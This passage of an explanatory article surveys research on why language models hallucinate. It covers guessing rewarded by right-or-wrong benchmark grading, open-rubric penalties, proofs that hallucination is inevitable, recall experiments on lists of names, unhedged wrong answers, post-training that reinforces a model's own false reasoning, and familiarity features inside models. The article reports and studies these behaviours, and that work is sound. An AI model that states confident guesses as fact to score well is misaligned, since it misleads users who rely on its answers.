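where opt is the lowest quiz error that a model of the given type could achieve with any parameters and any threshold. If models of that type can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all, opt is 1/2, and the bound becomes 1 − 1/C. "Who was the thousandth person to sign the pause letter?" has tens of thousands of plausible answers, so a guess is almost certain to be wrong. "Did this person sign?" has two, so a guess will be right about half the time. (The original inequality is no help with yes/no questions, because |V|/|E| is then at least 1 and cancels everything else.)

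This affects how much we can infer from a correct answer. A model that correctly answers "yes" may have guessed, but one that correctly names the thousandth signatory almost certainly had a source for the name.

"Who signed?" is easier to answer correctly than a question about the thousandth signatory, because it has many right answers and the model can choose among them. It can name only Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, whom news reports mention often. The risk of a false name grows when the user asks for fifty names, since the model soon runs out of famous ones. With a yes/no question, the model has no such choice, because the user picks the name. People are also more likely to ask about someone whose signature is in doubt, such as Hinton, than about a random member of the public, for whom "no" would nearly always be correct.

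### Why later training leaves models guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further on human ratings and automatically graded tasks. This stage, called post-training, reduces hallucinations and could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little reason to aim for this, because the tests they use to compare models give no credit for abstaining.

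Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than saying "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will gain a point about once in 365 tries and lose nothing on the rest.

The paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The older model has the higher accuracy, but if correct answers scored 1, wrong answers −1 and abstentions 0, it would average −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

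The researchers also looked at ten influential benchmarks from leaderboards as of June 2025, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply but 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a hallucination can still score higher than an admission of ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of right-or-wrong grading, and adds that language models used as graders tend to favour longer answers and sometimes mark fluent errors as correct.

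The remedy, long used in school exams, is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose the examiner wants answers only from those who are more than t confident, where t is between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. Someone who is right with probability c expects to score c − (1−c)·t/(1−t) by answering, which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t.

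With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, a misprint.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4×3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2×3 = 0.2, so the model should answer.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
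| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

All of this assumes that the model has a usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. A model that assigns a 95% probability to a false name will give that name under every rule in the table.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding abstention works in training as well as in scoring. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The broader claim that leaderboards are the reason commercial models keep guessing is plausible but harder to test. Developers also want to please users, many of whom would probably be annoyed by a chatbot that abstained on 63% of questions.

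### Open-rubric tests

Hallucination researchers have penalised wrong answers before, but Kalai and colleagues make a new proposal in their Nature article. They propose stating the scoring rule within each question, which they call an open rubric, and doing so in the main benchmarks instead of creating more specialised ones. They argue that the right penalty depends on the use, since a mistake about a lift's weight limit matters more than one about an acronym. If the rule is hidden, a model that abstains often will beat one that rarely abstains under some penalties and lose to it under others, whereas stating the rule allows one model to do well under all of them by adjusting how often it abstains.

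They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. With no rubric in the question, this method reduced both errors and accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would reject the method. With the rubric stated and a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models improved too.

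Much of that benefit comes from the penalty itself. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, the method still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Showing GPT-5 the rubric raised its starting score from 0.05 to 0.18, because it abstained more. The method also did well under an open rubric with no penalty, but there the researchers had changed it to pick the better of two answers, so that result isn't evidence for abstention.

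The models were overconfident even when the instructions stated the penalty for a mistake. At the harsher penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the agreement check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Stating the rule helps, but it doesn't make a model's confidence match its accuracy. Ordinary users also rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to withhold uncertain answers in tests that mention penalties and still guess elsewhere.

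At least one developer has begun to report scores of this kind. According to Horokh and Rizzo, Anthropic used a "net score" in 2026 that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. This is the company's own evaluation, not one of the ten benchmarks in the survey, and it is unclear whether any of those has changed its scoring since June 2025.

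### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers make a stronger claim than Kalai and colleagues: that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove a version of this with a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list every possible model and every possible question in order. They then define the "truth" so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. A variation makes each of them wrong on infinitely many questions.

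The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on questions like who signed the pause letter. It constructs a truth specifically so that the models get it wrong, and doesn't show that the facts people ask about are like that. The letter has a finite list of signatories, which a program could store. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes the related point in its introduction that computers can't compute most mathematical functions, yet are extremely useful because they can compute most of the functions people need.

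Whether hallucination is inevitable also depends on how it is defined. OpenAI's preprint gives the counterexample of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never states a falsehood. But Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output for each question, so by their definition this program hallucinates every time it abstains. A model that lacks the answer should abstain, so their result is better described as a proof that no model can answer everything correctly. OpenAI seems right that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, although a program that mostly abstains wouldn't be a very useful chatbot.

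A different line of theory studies that trade-off. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) builds on work by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which an algorithm is shown more and more valid statements from an unknown infinite set, one of a known list of candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan found an algorithm that eventually produces only new, valid statements, but it becomes increasingly conservative and may end up producing only a small part of the set. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most collections of candidates, a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, cannot both avoid invalid statements and eventually cover all the valid ones.

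Later papers study intermediate trade-offs between accuracy and breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for every combination of permitted error rate and breadth, there are sets for which an algorithm can achieve that combination but nothing stricter. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) examines how much of the valid set an algorithm can cover if it must eventually stop making errors. When listing who signed the pause letter, for example, a model that names only Musk and Bengio is accurate but narrow, while one that tries to name every obscure signatory will probably include some people who didn't sign.

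These results describe what happens as the number of training examples grows without limit, and most of them ignore how much computation is needed, so they don't give error rates for real models. Kalavasis and colleagues also found that adding examples of invalid statements, labelled as such, makes full coverage without errors possible in the long run. This suggests that correcting a model's mistakes in post-training can achieve something that more true text can't. Such corrections help less with arbitrary facts, since marking one wrong birthday as false still leaves 364 possible dates.

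Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document in its context, because a program can compare the output with the document and discard mistakes. The singleton bound therefore applies to recall from training, not to a model that finds the list of signatories through a search and reads it from context. If the search finds nothing, though, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

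## Experiments on recall from training: names, single facts and how sure the model sounds

If the statistical argument is right, models will make up facts they haven't learned. Researchers can test this by asking a model for a fact, without giving it a document or search tool, and comparing its answer with a reliable record. The published experiment most like asking a model who signed the pause letter used an encyclopedia's list of philosophers, many of them little known.

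### Continuing a list of names

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on process theism, roughly the view that God changes along with the world, includes a sentence listing people who have published a book defending the view. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, gave seven models the first 19 names and had each model continue the list. The article lists 26 more. The table shows the number of names in the sample output they printed for each model. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

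| Model | Names in the sample | Names on the real list | Examples of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15 | 0 | Robert J. Leary, Alan Tucker |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 0 | Robert McAfee Brown, John H. Cobb, Jr. |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9 | 2 | Charles Hartshorne, Mark McSwain |
| Falcon3-1B | 10 | 0 | C. S. Lewis, Peter L. Wurm |
| Falcon3-3B | 16 | 0 | J. I. Packer, Bernard Auchincloss |
| Falcon3-7B | 7 | 3 | David R. Tracy, John D. Capes |
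| Falcon3-10B | 9 | 5 | Hank Keeton, Alan I. Megill |

Du and Tanaka-Ishii classify the two largest Falcon models as recalling and the other five as hallucinating. That is generous to Falcon3-10B, since four of the nine names it gave aren't on the list. Several of the wrong names belong to real people, though Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe them as non-existent. One is C. S. Lewis, who wrote the Narnia books. Another is Hartshorne, whom the prompt mentions as one of the two thinkers whose ideas the listed authors drew on. "John H. Cobb, Jr." looks like a garbled copy of John B. Cobb, Jr., whose name was also in the prompt.

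C. Robert Mesle's case is harder to judge. Two of the models added him, and he did write an introduction to process theology. He isn't on the encyclopedia's list, but the list isn't presented as complete, so his absence doesn't show that the models were wrong to add him. The pause letter is easier to check, because a person either signed it or didn't.

The experiment illustrates what wrong names look like but doesn't measure how often they occur. Du and Tanaka-Ishii printed one sample per model, chosen to contain at least five names, and used a temperature at which another run would probably produce different names. The task was to continue an encyclopedia sentence, which also leaves a model no natural place to write "I don't know".

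The paper mainly examines a possible warning sign called the correlation dimension. The logarithms of a model's next-token probabilities serve as the coordinates of a point, so a text becomes a sequence of points, one for each token. S(ε) is the fraction of pairs of points that are less than ε apart. For small ε, S(ε) grows roughly in proportion to ε^d, where d is the correlation dimension. It averages around 6 on ordinary articles. On the process theism article, it was 8.49 for Falcon3-10B and 6.68 for Falcon3-7B, but between 3.14 and 4.42 for the other five models.

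Du and Tanaka-Ishii suggest that a model without the names can only imitate the format of a list, so its predictions keep returning to similar states. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one article, which stood out among 60 because the models' scores on it differed so much. The method also needs the full set of probabilities, which companies usually don't release for their commercial models.

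*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested which wrong names models pick by having them choose between two scientists. The errors seemed to follow associations between a person and a field, an award or an institution, rather than fame. A Claude model on a low reasoning setting chose wrongly 17.4% of the time when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two, and 34.2% of the time otherwise. For the pause letter, this suggests that the risk comes less from Hinton's fame than from how often his name appears near open letters about AI.

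How often models make up answers also depends on the type of fact. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked models about invented subjects, using 15 kinds of relation between a subject and a fact about it. For some relations, a single linear formula roughly converts a model's internal representation of the subject into the answer. Models were more likely to make up answers for these relations, perhaps because the formula gives a plausible output for any subject. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

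### Whether the wording gives errors away

Users normally see a model's wording but not its probabilities, so hedges such as "I think" or "might" would be useful if they tended to accompany wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by putting 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each question was asked both in full and with its subject missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers.

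Two of the researchers then scored the answers for correctness and wording. They coded an answer as hedged if it used phrases such as "I think" or "might", as assertive if it used words such as "definitely", and as in between if it was a plain statement or used a milder qualifier such as "likely".

The models answered 98.3% of the complete questions and got 39.1% of those answers wrong. When the subject was missing, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time, and got 52.0% of their remaining answers wrong. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge and only 2.1% used assertive wording, so the typical error was a plain statement of fact whose wording gave readers no reason to doubt it.

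Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, 64.0% of the time compared with 40.2%. But the models hedged only about one answer in six, so most of the errors were in unhedged answers. The percentages imply that a reader who discarded every hedged answer would have removed about 130 of roughly 520 errors, along with about 70 correct answers.

Sadi and colleagues summarise this with a measure called AUROC. Here, it is the probability that a reader given one random wrong answer and one random right answer can identify the wrong one by guessing that it is the more hedged of the two. If the answers are equally hedged, the reader tosses a coin. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The models' wording scored 0.56. The score was low mainly because in about 70% of such pairs both answers carried a hedge or neither did, so the guess came down to a coin toss.

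These totals combine complete questions with deliberately defective ones, but leaving out the defective ones makes little difference. On the complete questions alone, the models hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers and 8.2% of their right ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.57. When a question's subject was missing, the models had to guess whom it was about before they could answer. Surprisingly, they still hedged only 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions, an increase small enough to be chance.

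The error rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. On complete questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, 18.4% of answers were wrong, compared with 45.3% on questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Fourteen questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models couldn't see, and excluding those questions lowers the overall error rate on complete questions from 39.1% to 34.1%. The study included no proprietary models and used little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the 75.3% figure isn't an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude.

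A model that hedges poorly may still be well calibrated. It might assign low probabilities to its wrong answers and still state them all without hedging. Sadi and colleagues couldn't check whether the models did this, because the service that hosted them returned no probabilities.

### False statements that training reinforces

Kalai and colleagues trace errors to facts missing from the training text and to tests that reward guessing. Both explanations concern what a model does when it lacks an answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that later training can also teach a model specific falsehoods that the model itself made up.

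Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning typically has the model attempt each question several times, checks only the final answers, and makes everything in the successful attempts more likely. This works well in mathematics, where making a mistake and then correcting it is often a useful step. In the paper's factual example, the model correctly answers Mount Everest, but its reasoning first places the mountain in Arizona and then takes this back. The reward for the correct answer also reinforces the false sentence about Arizona.

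Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families in this way, using 3,609 questions from TriviaQA and, in separate runs, the same number of questions about a set of stories. They took false statements from the reasoning in successful attempts and turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the model's false statement among the options. They then measured how often the model chose that statement just before the relevant update, and how often on average over the rest of training.

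The models chose these falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often after the updates. For comparison, the researchers collected false statements that the models made about questions outside the training set, which earned no reward. The models chose those only 0.17 points more often. The effect appeared in all six models and persisted through a second round of training. The models learned retracted falsehoods about as strongly as the rest.

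The effect was generally strongest on hard questions, probably because of how the training method scales its rewards. The method compares each attempt with the others on the same question, so a rare success counts for more. If a fraction p of the attempts succeed, the weight on each success is √((1−p)/p). With one success in eight attempts the weight is about 2.6, and with seven in eight it is about 0.4. A lucky guess on an obscure fact therefore strongly reinforces any false statements that came before it.

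Training also made the models less likely to reject their own falsehoods. When "none of the above" replaced one of the other options, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training had rewarded the falsehood. So this kind of training may produce something like false beliefs, as well as a habit of guessing. If a model wrote "Hinton signed the pause letter" while reaching a correct answer about something else, it could become slightly more likely to repeat the claim.

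An increase of about five points on a multiple-choice test is modest, and choosing a falsehood from a list isn't the same as producing it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal partly address this by showing that the probability of the model writing the false statement also rose sharply after the update. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained false statements, so even a small effect could matter. It isn't clear how much this happens in commercial models, whose developers may check the reasoning or filter the questions.

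### Signals of familiarity inside the model

Even if a model's wording rarely shows that it lacks an answer, its internal activity can differ between names it knows and names it doesn't. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for such differences with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Some features were active mainly on known names and others mainly on unknown ones.

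Artificially strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline almost every question about unknown names. Strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

In 2025, Anthropic found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that stops the model from answering unless it recognises the subject. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model usually replied that he plays chess.

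The same thing can happen without any interference if a name is only half familiar. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave a famous one that he didn't write. When they asked about a less prominent researcher, it answered that it couldn't name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known" features, which was apparently enough to stop the model from declining to answer. It then named a paper that suited his field.

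If this mechanism is common, it would help explain why Hinton is a harder case than an obscure engineer. Any large model will recognize Hinton's name, whether or not it has retained what he said about the pause letter. The engineer's name is more likely to trigger "I don't know". This is an inference from results for other names, because none of these experiments covered the letter.

Later work confirms that a model's familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether its answer will be right. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. Even in the smallest model, measurements taken before it began to answer distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. But under strict grading, that model was consistently correct about none of 42 famous athletes, and the largest about only 19. Despite having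 a nearly perfect signal for unfamiliar names, the four models declined only twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about real and invented athletes.

Developers can train a model to act on such a signal, and changing the signal then changes the model's behaviour. In a second paper, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) shifted Gemma-4-12B's internal activity along a single direction associated with familiarity. Shifting it one way raised the refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and shifting it the other way cut the rate on unknown names from 73% to zero. Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the study's twelve models that declined to answer without such interference.

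These interventions are less conclusive than they look, because researchers often push a feature far beyond any value it takes in normal use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) applied a stricter test to the features from *Do I Know This Entity?*. The test copied the value a feature had on an unknown name into the model while it processed a question about a known one. If the model relied on that feature to decide whether to answer, it should have declined about as often as it does for unknown names. The swap reproduced only a small fraction of the difference between known and unknown names. A different feature, connected with refusing instructions, did have a clear effect at natural values, so the test can detect such effects.

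Che and Li's result weakens the simple account in which one feature works like a switch. The model may still use familiarity, since the same information may exist in several places and a test of one feature would miss the others. Che and Li tested small open models, so their result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's findings about Claude, though Anthropic's researchers also needed unusually strong interventions to get interesting effects.

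*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a signal that perfectly separated invented entities from real ones but made the model less likely to refuse. When the question was about the capital of "Norlandia", a much stronger tendency to repeat the start of the invented name outweighed it.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a broader explanation of why such signals fail. They compared the model's score for its most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of a reply such as "I don't know". Across ten models, the answer still scored higher on 27% of unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% to 41%. Parts of the model that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, while parts that favour abstaining acted later and often too weakly to reverse the preference. Two of the three question sets came with a text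 to read, so this isn't purely a finding about recall.

These signals are useful in practice even if nobody fully understands how models use them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program on the activity of the parts they had identified. Its decisions about whether to answer were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the models' own scores. Such a check can spot an unfamiliar name, but it will help less in the more dangerous case where the person is familiar and the fact is missing.

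### Error rates and abstention rates

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports some of the most recent figures for commercial models. It tested three models on the names of public figures and on control names, some invented and some slightly altered from real names. None of the three was its developer's most capable model at the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
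| Claimed to know a real public figure | 92.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Gave the right occupation, if it claimed to know the person | 92.6% | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| Gave the right country of residence, if it claimed to know the person | 87.2% | 87.9% | 87.2% |
| Claimed to know an invented name | 5.1% | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Took an altered name for the real person | 66.0% | 95.3% | 79.2% |

The models were almost equally accurate about the real people they recognised, but Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed to know an invented person about four times as often as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude's caution also led it to fail to recognise more of the real people. The last row is harder to judge, because users often want a slightly wrong name treated as a misspelling, but doing so is a mistake if the name belongs to somebody else.

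These error rates cover only occupation and country, which are easy facts about well-documented people. The study also treated Wikidata, a public database, as correct, though people move and databases go out of date. Models would probably make more errors if asked whether one of these people signed a particular letter.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a wider range of models about people with varying amounts of public exposure, and the models also differed in how readily they abstained. When the person was obscure, some models often answered "unknown", while others wrote a confident biography every time.

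Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, and a developer could report a rise in accuracy as progress even though hallucination had got worse. Suppose GPT-5-mini had guessed on every SimpleQA question it declined, and one guess in ten had been right. Its accuracy would have risen from 16% to about 22%, but its share of wrong answers would have risen from 21% to about 78%.

A model's error rate also depends on what researchers divide its errors by. The table below shows SimpleQA error rates for GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini using three common denominators.

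| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 77% | 21% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 79% | 57% |
| Questions it didn't get right | 97% | 25% |

The second measure is the most useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have. The third comes closest to measuring how often a model makes something up when it lacks the answer. A model that learns many new facts can make fewer errors overall but do worse on the third measure, if it guesses at a larger share of the questions it still can't answer. "Hallucination rate" can refer to any of the three, so two published rates may not be comparable.

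Raters can mislabel abstentions even when they mostly agree with each other. The two raters in *Wrong with Confidence* agreed on 92.5% of their correctness labels, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later audit reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, which changed the figures from an earlier version of the paper.

Short-answer tests also differ from ordinary use. Their questions are usually complete and have one agreed answer, but Sadi and colleagues cite an analysis of almost 370,000 real queries in which missing information was associated with more hallucination. Many people now use chatbots that can search the web, where the task is to find and read the right page rather than recall a fact. A short answer also usually contains only one claim. If a model had a 5% chance of getting each name wrong, and the errors were independent, a list of fifty signatories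 would be entirely correct only about 8% of the time.

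## Experiments on long text: errors while writing it and errors while reading it back

A list of fifty signatories is easier to mark than a biography or a report because every entry is the same kind of claim. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that about 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it didn't. Researchers therefore split long answers into single claims and score each one. They test separately whether a model can find a detail in a long text it has been given.

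### Scoring an answer one claim at a time

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model roughly split each biography into atomic claims, and annotators revised the split. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, unsupported or irrelevant. A biography's FActScore is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average over the people it agreed to write about. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%.

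The 28.5% of Perplexity's claims that lowered its score include irrelevant claims as well as unsupported ones. The published totals imply that only about 12% of its claims were unsupported, while 16% were irrelevant. Perplexity often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

An "unsupported" claim isn't always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. One biography, for example, called the baseball player Eric Hacker his league's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. For another seven, Wikipedia didn't mention something it probably would have if it were true. Three were the annotators' mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia was wrong.

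FActScore also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can improve its score by writing less. LongFact, a 2024 set of questions on many subjects, uses a measure called F1@K to correct for this. K is the number of supported claims a reader would want, and an answer with fewer loses marks. According to Bang and colleagues, LongFact's automatic checker, SAFE, has a language model split an answer into claims and compares each with Google search results instead of a fixed reference. By default it searches five times per claim.

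SAFE uses only the snippets Google displays. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, point out that it can therefore reject a true claim whose support is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared three automatic checkers with the majority verdict of three people on 786 claims. FActScore's automatic version agreed with the majority on 70% of claims, SAFE on 84%, and their own checker, which tries Wikipedia first and then Google, on 89%. A checker that disagrees with people about one claim in ten can still show that a model with 40% errors is worse than one with 10%, but it isn't much use for distinguishing error rates of 1% and 2%.

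### Why recent error rates differ so much

Newer models make far fewer errors on these tests. The table shows the share of wrong claims that OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The LongFact rows cover questions about particular people, places and other things.

| | GPT-5 (thinking) | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, no web search | 1.4% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| LongFact, with web search | 0.8% | 5.1% | not given |
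| FActScore, no web search | 3.7% | 24.2% | 5.6% |
| FActScore, with web search | 1.0% | 5.7% | not given |

Without web search, GPT-4o did better on LongFact than either of the newer reasoning models, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, which quotes a report in Nature. On the FActScore biographies, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o.

Fan and colleagues found much higher hallucination rates by asking harder questions and requiring a source for every claim. Their questions cover court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and computer code, and half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Each conversation has two follow-up questions. A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't contain what the model attributes to it. Averaged over the four fields, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate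 of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2 in thinking mode had rates of 53.8% and 38.2%. Stronger models have since replaced both.

Searching removed most of the bad references but fewer of the bad details. On research questions, it cut Opus's share of claims with a failed reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source still didn't support 29.5% of its claims. Some of those claims may have been true, since a model can state a correct fact and cite the wrong paper. The models were much more likely to abstain when Fan and colleagues asked short questions, perhaps because a long answer can continue without the missing fact.

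So the 1% and 60% figures are both reasonable measurements, the first for well-documented subjects and the second for obscure ones with exact citations. The rate in ordinary use probably falls between them. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic with browsing on, OpenAI found that 4.5% of GPT-5's claims in thinking mode were incorrect, compared with 12.7% of o3's.

### Errors late in an answer and on rarer subjects

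All three systems in the 2023 study made more errors about people whom the training text mentioned less often. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often to 16% for those mentioned least. Perplexity's score also fell, although it could look people up.

Later parts of an answer were also less accurate than earlier parts. Min and colleagues suggested that this happens because biographies usually begin with facts that many sources repeat, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake may cause later ones.

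Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using GPT-4o. They first confirmed that longer answers are less accurate per claim. When they asked for 100-word biographies, 94.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 90.5% when they asked for 500 words. For descriptions of things other than people, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If a 500-word biography contains the same claims as the 100-word version plus four times as many new ones, about 10.5% of the new claims must be wrong, nearly twice the 5.5% error rate in the short version.

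They then put a mistake into the first sentence, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. The rest of the biography was no less accurate than usual. The amount of text before a passage also made little difference. A 200-word section on someone's career was about 92% accurate whether it followed 100 words on their early life or 400.

Accuracy did fall when the model had to write more about one subject. It was 2 to 3 percentage points lower when the model wrote 400 words on a single part of someone's life than when it divided the same length between two parts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it recalls reliably and continues with ones it recalls less reliably.

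*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that errors in long summaries, such as those of 800 words, also concentrate towards the end. Running out of knowledge is a poor explanation for these errors, because the source document supplies the facts, so something else probably contributes when a model reads from context.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones. This doesn't show that length causes the errors, since a model may write more when it lacks a fact.

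### What a 3% error rate means for a whole answer

If an answer contains 40 atomic claims, each with a 97% chance of being true, it will have 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, so about 70% of such answers will contain at least one false claim. Even if each claim has a 99% chance of being true, about a third of answers will contain an error.

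The chance that an answer has no errors depends on whether errors occur independently, though the expected number of errors does not. If errors always came in groups of four, an average of 1.2 per answer would mean that 30% of answers contained a group and 70% had no errors. A reader who found one mistake in such an answer would have good reason to expect three more.

In OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5's answers averaged 7.2 correct claims, which at an error rate of 4.5% per claim implies about 7.5 claims per answer. If errors were independent and all answers were about that long, about 29% of answers would contain at least one error. OpenAI reports that 4.8% contained a *major* incorrect claim. Minor errors may explain much of the gap, but some of it could come from errors clustering in the same answers.

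### Errors that build on earlier errors

The best-known experiment on clustering is by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions, about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always answered "Yes" or "No" before explaining, and these answers were often wrong.

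GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether any senator from New Hampshire had studied at the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. It answered no when asked in a new session whether Hale had studied there, and said he went to Bowdoin. When Zhang and colleagues checked the models' false explanations this way, ChatGPT identified 67% of its explanations as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. So the models usually had the information they needed to avoid the false explanations. But once a wrong "Yes" is in the context, a sentence that supports it is a more likely continuation than one that contradicts it.

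Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed every error on the senator questions. It helped less on the flight questions, where one mistake in the reasoning could lead to others. These were 2023 models, and many current ones reason before answering by default.

A newer experiment suggests that errors can also build on one another when the model doesn't know the facts. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 wrong answers to obscure questions from three chat models, replaced the first false fact in each and had the model continue. When they inserted the correct fact, the share of answers containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But inserting a different false fact reduced later errors about as much. When asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases.

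It is hard to tell how much of that fall came from breaking a chain of errors. The researchers had chosen answers in which further claims built on the first mistake, so nearly all of them already contained later errors, and almost any rewriting would probably have reduced the number that did.

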